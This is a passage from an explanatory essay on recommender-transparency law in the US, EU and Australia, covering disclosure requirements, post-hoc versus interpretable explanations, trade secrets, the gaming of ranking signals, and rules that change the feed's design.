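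The United States has no federal equivalent, and state laws vary. Texas's HB 20, passed in 2021, requires large platforms to disclose how they curate content and use ranking algorithms, in enough detail for users to make an informed choice about using the service. A platform could probably satisfy this with a page like the one it writes for Article 27. A 2024 Minnesota law requires more useful evidence. Platforms must disclose how they assess the quality of content and publish results from product experiments on 1,000 or more users. Those results could show how a ranking change affected people, though a company could split its tests into smaller ones to stay below the threshold.

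Unlike European disclosure laws, American ones must comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. California's AB 587 required platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that this requirement probably violated X's free speech rights, and California later agreed not to enforce it. A law that requires figures, such as how many posts came from accounts the user follows, may be easier to defend than one that requires a company's opinion on a controversial subject.

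### Should the law specify the kind of explanation?

None of these laws states whether an explanation may come from a post-hoc method or must come from a model people can read. *Explainable AI Policy* (Witzel, Gonnet and Snider, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that this distinction should be central to policy. It calls post-hoc explanations "guestimates" and warns that an official who relies on one to check for discrimination may look at the wrong inputs.

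They propose that governments set "no-go" zones where post-hoc explanations aren't acceptable, depending on the type of use and the possible harm. In law enforcement, finance and health care, they would allow such explanations only as a last resort, if at all. They also suggest considering mandatory audits and certification for high-impact uses. For each use, policy makers would have to decide who needs the explanation and for what purpose. They criticize policies for rarely acknowledging that a developer repairing a model and a customer refused a loan need different explanations.

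The argument about post-hoc methods is sound and is consistent with Bordt and colleagues' warning about explanations from a provider whose interests oppose the recipient's. The claim that an interpretable alternative always exists is much weaker. Witzel and colleagues all work for PolyML, an AI company, and their paper promotes Fiins, a technique that selects a few important inputs, usually three to seven, before training. They say the resulting model is interpretable whatever algorithm it uses.

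But someone can know a model's inputs without knowing how it uses them. Even a neural network with five inputs can combine them in ways nobody would guess. A ranking model would also probably predict much worse if it had to represent a user's history of several hundred actions with seven numbers.

Witzel and colleagues see less reason for concern about black-box models in online advertising and web search. They don't discuss social-media feeds, which resemble advertising when the question is why someone saw a cake photo, but can resemble lending when a creator loses most of their income. Separating uses of lower and higher concern would therefore be more useful for individual decisions within a feed than for the feed as a whole. A law could require platforms to disclose the rule or label behind a demotion, the source that retrieved a post, and the action weights. It could allow post-hoc methods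 for individual predictions if the platform states which question the method answers and how often its explanations pass a deletion test.

### Documentation, data, code and research

Demands for transparency often don't specify what a platform should disclose. *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, Tech Policy Press, 2022) sorts the possibilities into four groups.

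| Kind of disclosure | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Reasons for individual posts, inferred interests, a public log of major changes | Readers have to trust the company |
| Data | What people saw and how they reacted | Data alone often can't show what caused an effect |
| Code | The ranking formula | The results also depend on what people post and how they behave |
| Research | Experiments with outside academics, audits | It requires the platform's cooperation |

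Their remark about code applies well to X's later release of its weights. A high weight on one kind of post doesn't mean people will see much of it, because there may be little of it to show. For example, a feed that strongly favours local news will still contain almost none in a town where nobody posts any.

Some of their proposals for documentation go beyond what Article 27 requires. A platform could answer "why not" questions from people who expected to see something and didn't. It could also announce when it is using emergency settings, for example during an election. Answering "why not" questions well would be hard for retrieval, which leaves out millions of posts for each user, but an announcement would need only one sentence from someone who knows the emergency settings are on.

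Data can be misleadingly incomplete. Facebook once gave researchers a large dataset of shared web addresses that turned out to lack data from about half of its American users. Companies have also dismissed outside studies for relying on partial data, though Stray and colleagues observe that better access is supposed to solve that problem. Sharing data can also threaten users' privacy. One remedy, differential privacy, adds random noise to totals so that nobody can identify an individual, but the noise can make it hard to replicate earlier research.

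In 2022, Stray and colleagues expected audits to provide most of the benefits of open code and data without making either public, but they knew of no good example of a completed recommender audit. They also warned that assessing many harms would require experiments, and that legal audits probably wouldn't cover everything outsiders care about. Of the laws described here, Minnesota's comes closest to requiring platforms to publish experimental results. The DSA gives researchers data but doesn't let them change anyone's feed, so they still need browser extensions or a willing platform to test the effects of a different ranking.

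### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies object that explanations reveal valuable secrets. EU law protects those secrets only in part. A platform can remove confidential information from the public versions of its risk and audit reports, but must give the full versions to regulators. If a researcher's data request would expose trade secrets, the platform can ask for the request to be changed. In C-203/22, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the individual's.

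How much secrecy a feed needs depends on what the company would have to reveal. A rival that learned X's weight for a reply would still lack the trained model and the engagement data, which are much harder to reproduce. An explanation such as "We found this post because you follow its author" reveals no secrets. Stray and colleagues accept that some secrets are legitimate but think much of the resistance to disclosure comes from wanting to avoid embarrassment. They cite Meta executives who worried about "giving away too much" after people used the company's data tools to find unflattering results.

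Gaming is the stronger objection. An author who knows that X gives copied links a high weight can ask followers to copy the link to every post. If enough of them do, a copied link is no longer evidence that someone found the post worth sharing, and the ranking gets worse for everyone. X withheld the instructions for its spam classifier to prevent this kind of gaming.

But people who post already learn by trial and error what ranks well, as publishers did after Facebook's 2018 change. Secrecy slows this learning most for people who can't test hundreds of posts, so it may favour professional manipulators over ordinary users. The risk of disclosing a signal also depends on how easy it is to fake. A platform risks little by revealing that it favours accounts the user follows, because spammers can't make strangers follow them.

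The Commission refuses to publish its tests of TikTok for the same reason a platform refuses to publish its filters. In both cases, confidential, independent review is a reasonable compromise. The public then has to trust the reviewer, which is easier if the reviewer publishes its results and enough of its method for others to attempt a similar test.

### Changing the feed instead of explaining it

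Some critics think laws ask platforms to explain the wrong thing. If Narayanan is right that ranking algorithms are simple but have complex social effects, a law that exposes how the algorithms work will mostly reveal a standard engagement predictor. The TikTok investigation supports this view to some extent. Officials said it addressed "a business model", and as a remedy they want TikTok to change its feed so that recommendations are based on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as how long they watch.

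The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would turn part of this into law. As Martin describes it, platforms could not rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Much would depend on how the final law defines "solely". Suppose a platform ranks videos by

$$S=0.99\,E+0.01\,Q$$

where *E* is predicted engagement and *Q* is how worthwhile children say such videos are, both on the same scale. The platform no longer relies solely on engagement, but the order of the feed would hardly change. A regulator could detect this by ranking the same candidates with and without *Q* and counting how many change places, so even a law about the feed's design would need some access to its workings.

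Competition law can also limit the objectives a recommender serves. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) compares recommendations with independent advice and identifies fifteen other objectives that may lead platforms away from giving such advice, including earning money from other companies' sales. The EU's Digital Markets Act constrains some of these, for instance through its ranking rules. If somebody discloses that a recommendation earns the platform a commission, a user may not need an analysis of embeddings to object to it.

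In 2024, New York and California passed laws that require platforms to get parental consent before showing minors personalised feeds that the laws call "addictive".

In September 2026, Australia's government moved ahead with a plan that would go further by making algorithmic feeds opt-in and chronological order the default (Hutchinson, 2026, *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*). Meta and other companies reply that people say they want chronological feeds but use the apps less when they get them. Hutchinson asks whether lower use would be bad for anyone but the companies.

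The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment supports the companies' prediction about time spent, though it found no significant change in political attitudes. The X experiment suggests that a new default also wouldn't undo the algorithm's past influence on whom people follow. Neither experiment shows what would happen if a whole country changed its default. Authors might then post less outrage, or just post more often, since chronological order puts the newest posts first.

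A default of this kind would explain why a post came first better than any method for explaining a ranking model. It would be less helpful for an author with no followers, whose flood video might reach nobody in the town unless people shared it or searched for it. Many users might also turn the algorithm back on to find posts like that one. Australia's plan could give researchers unusually good evidence if the government moved randomly chosen users to the new default first and required platforms to report what changed.
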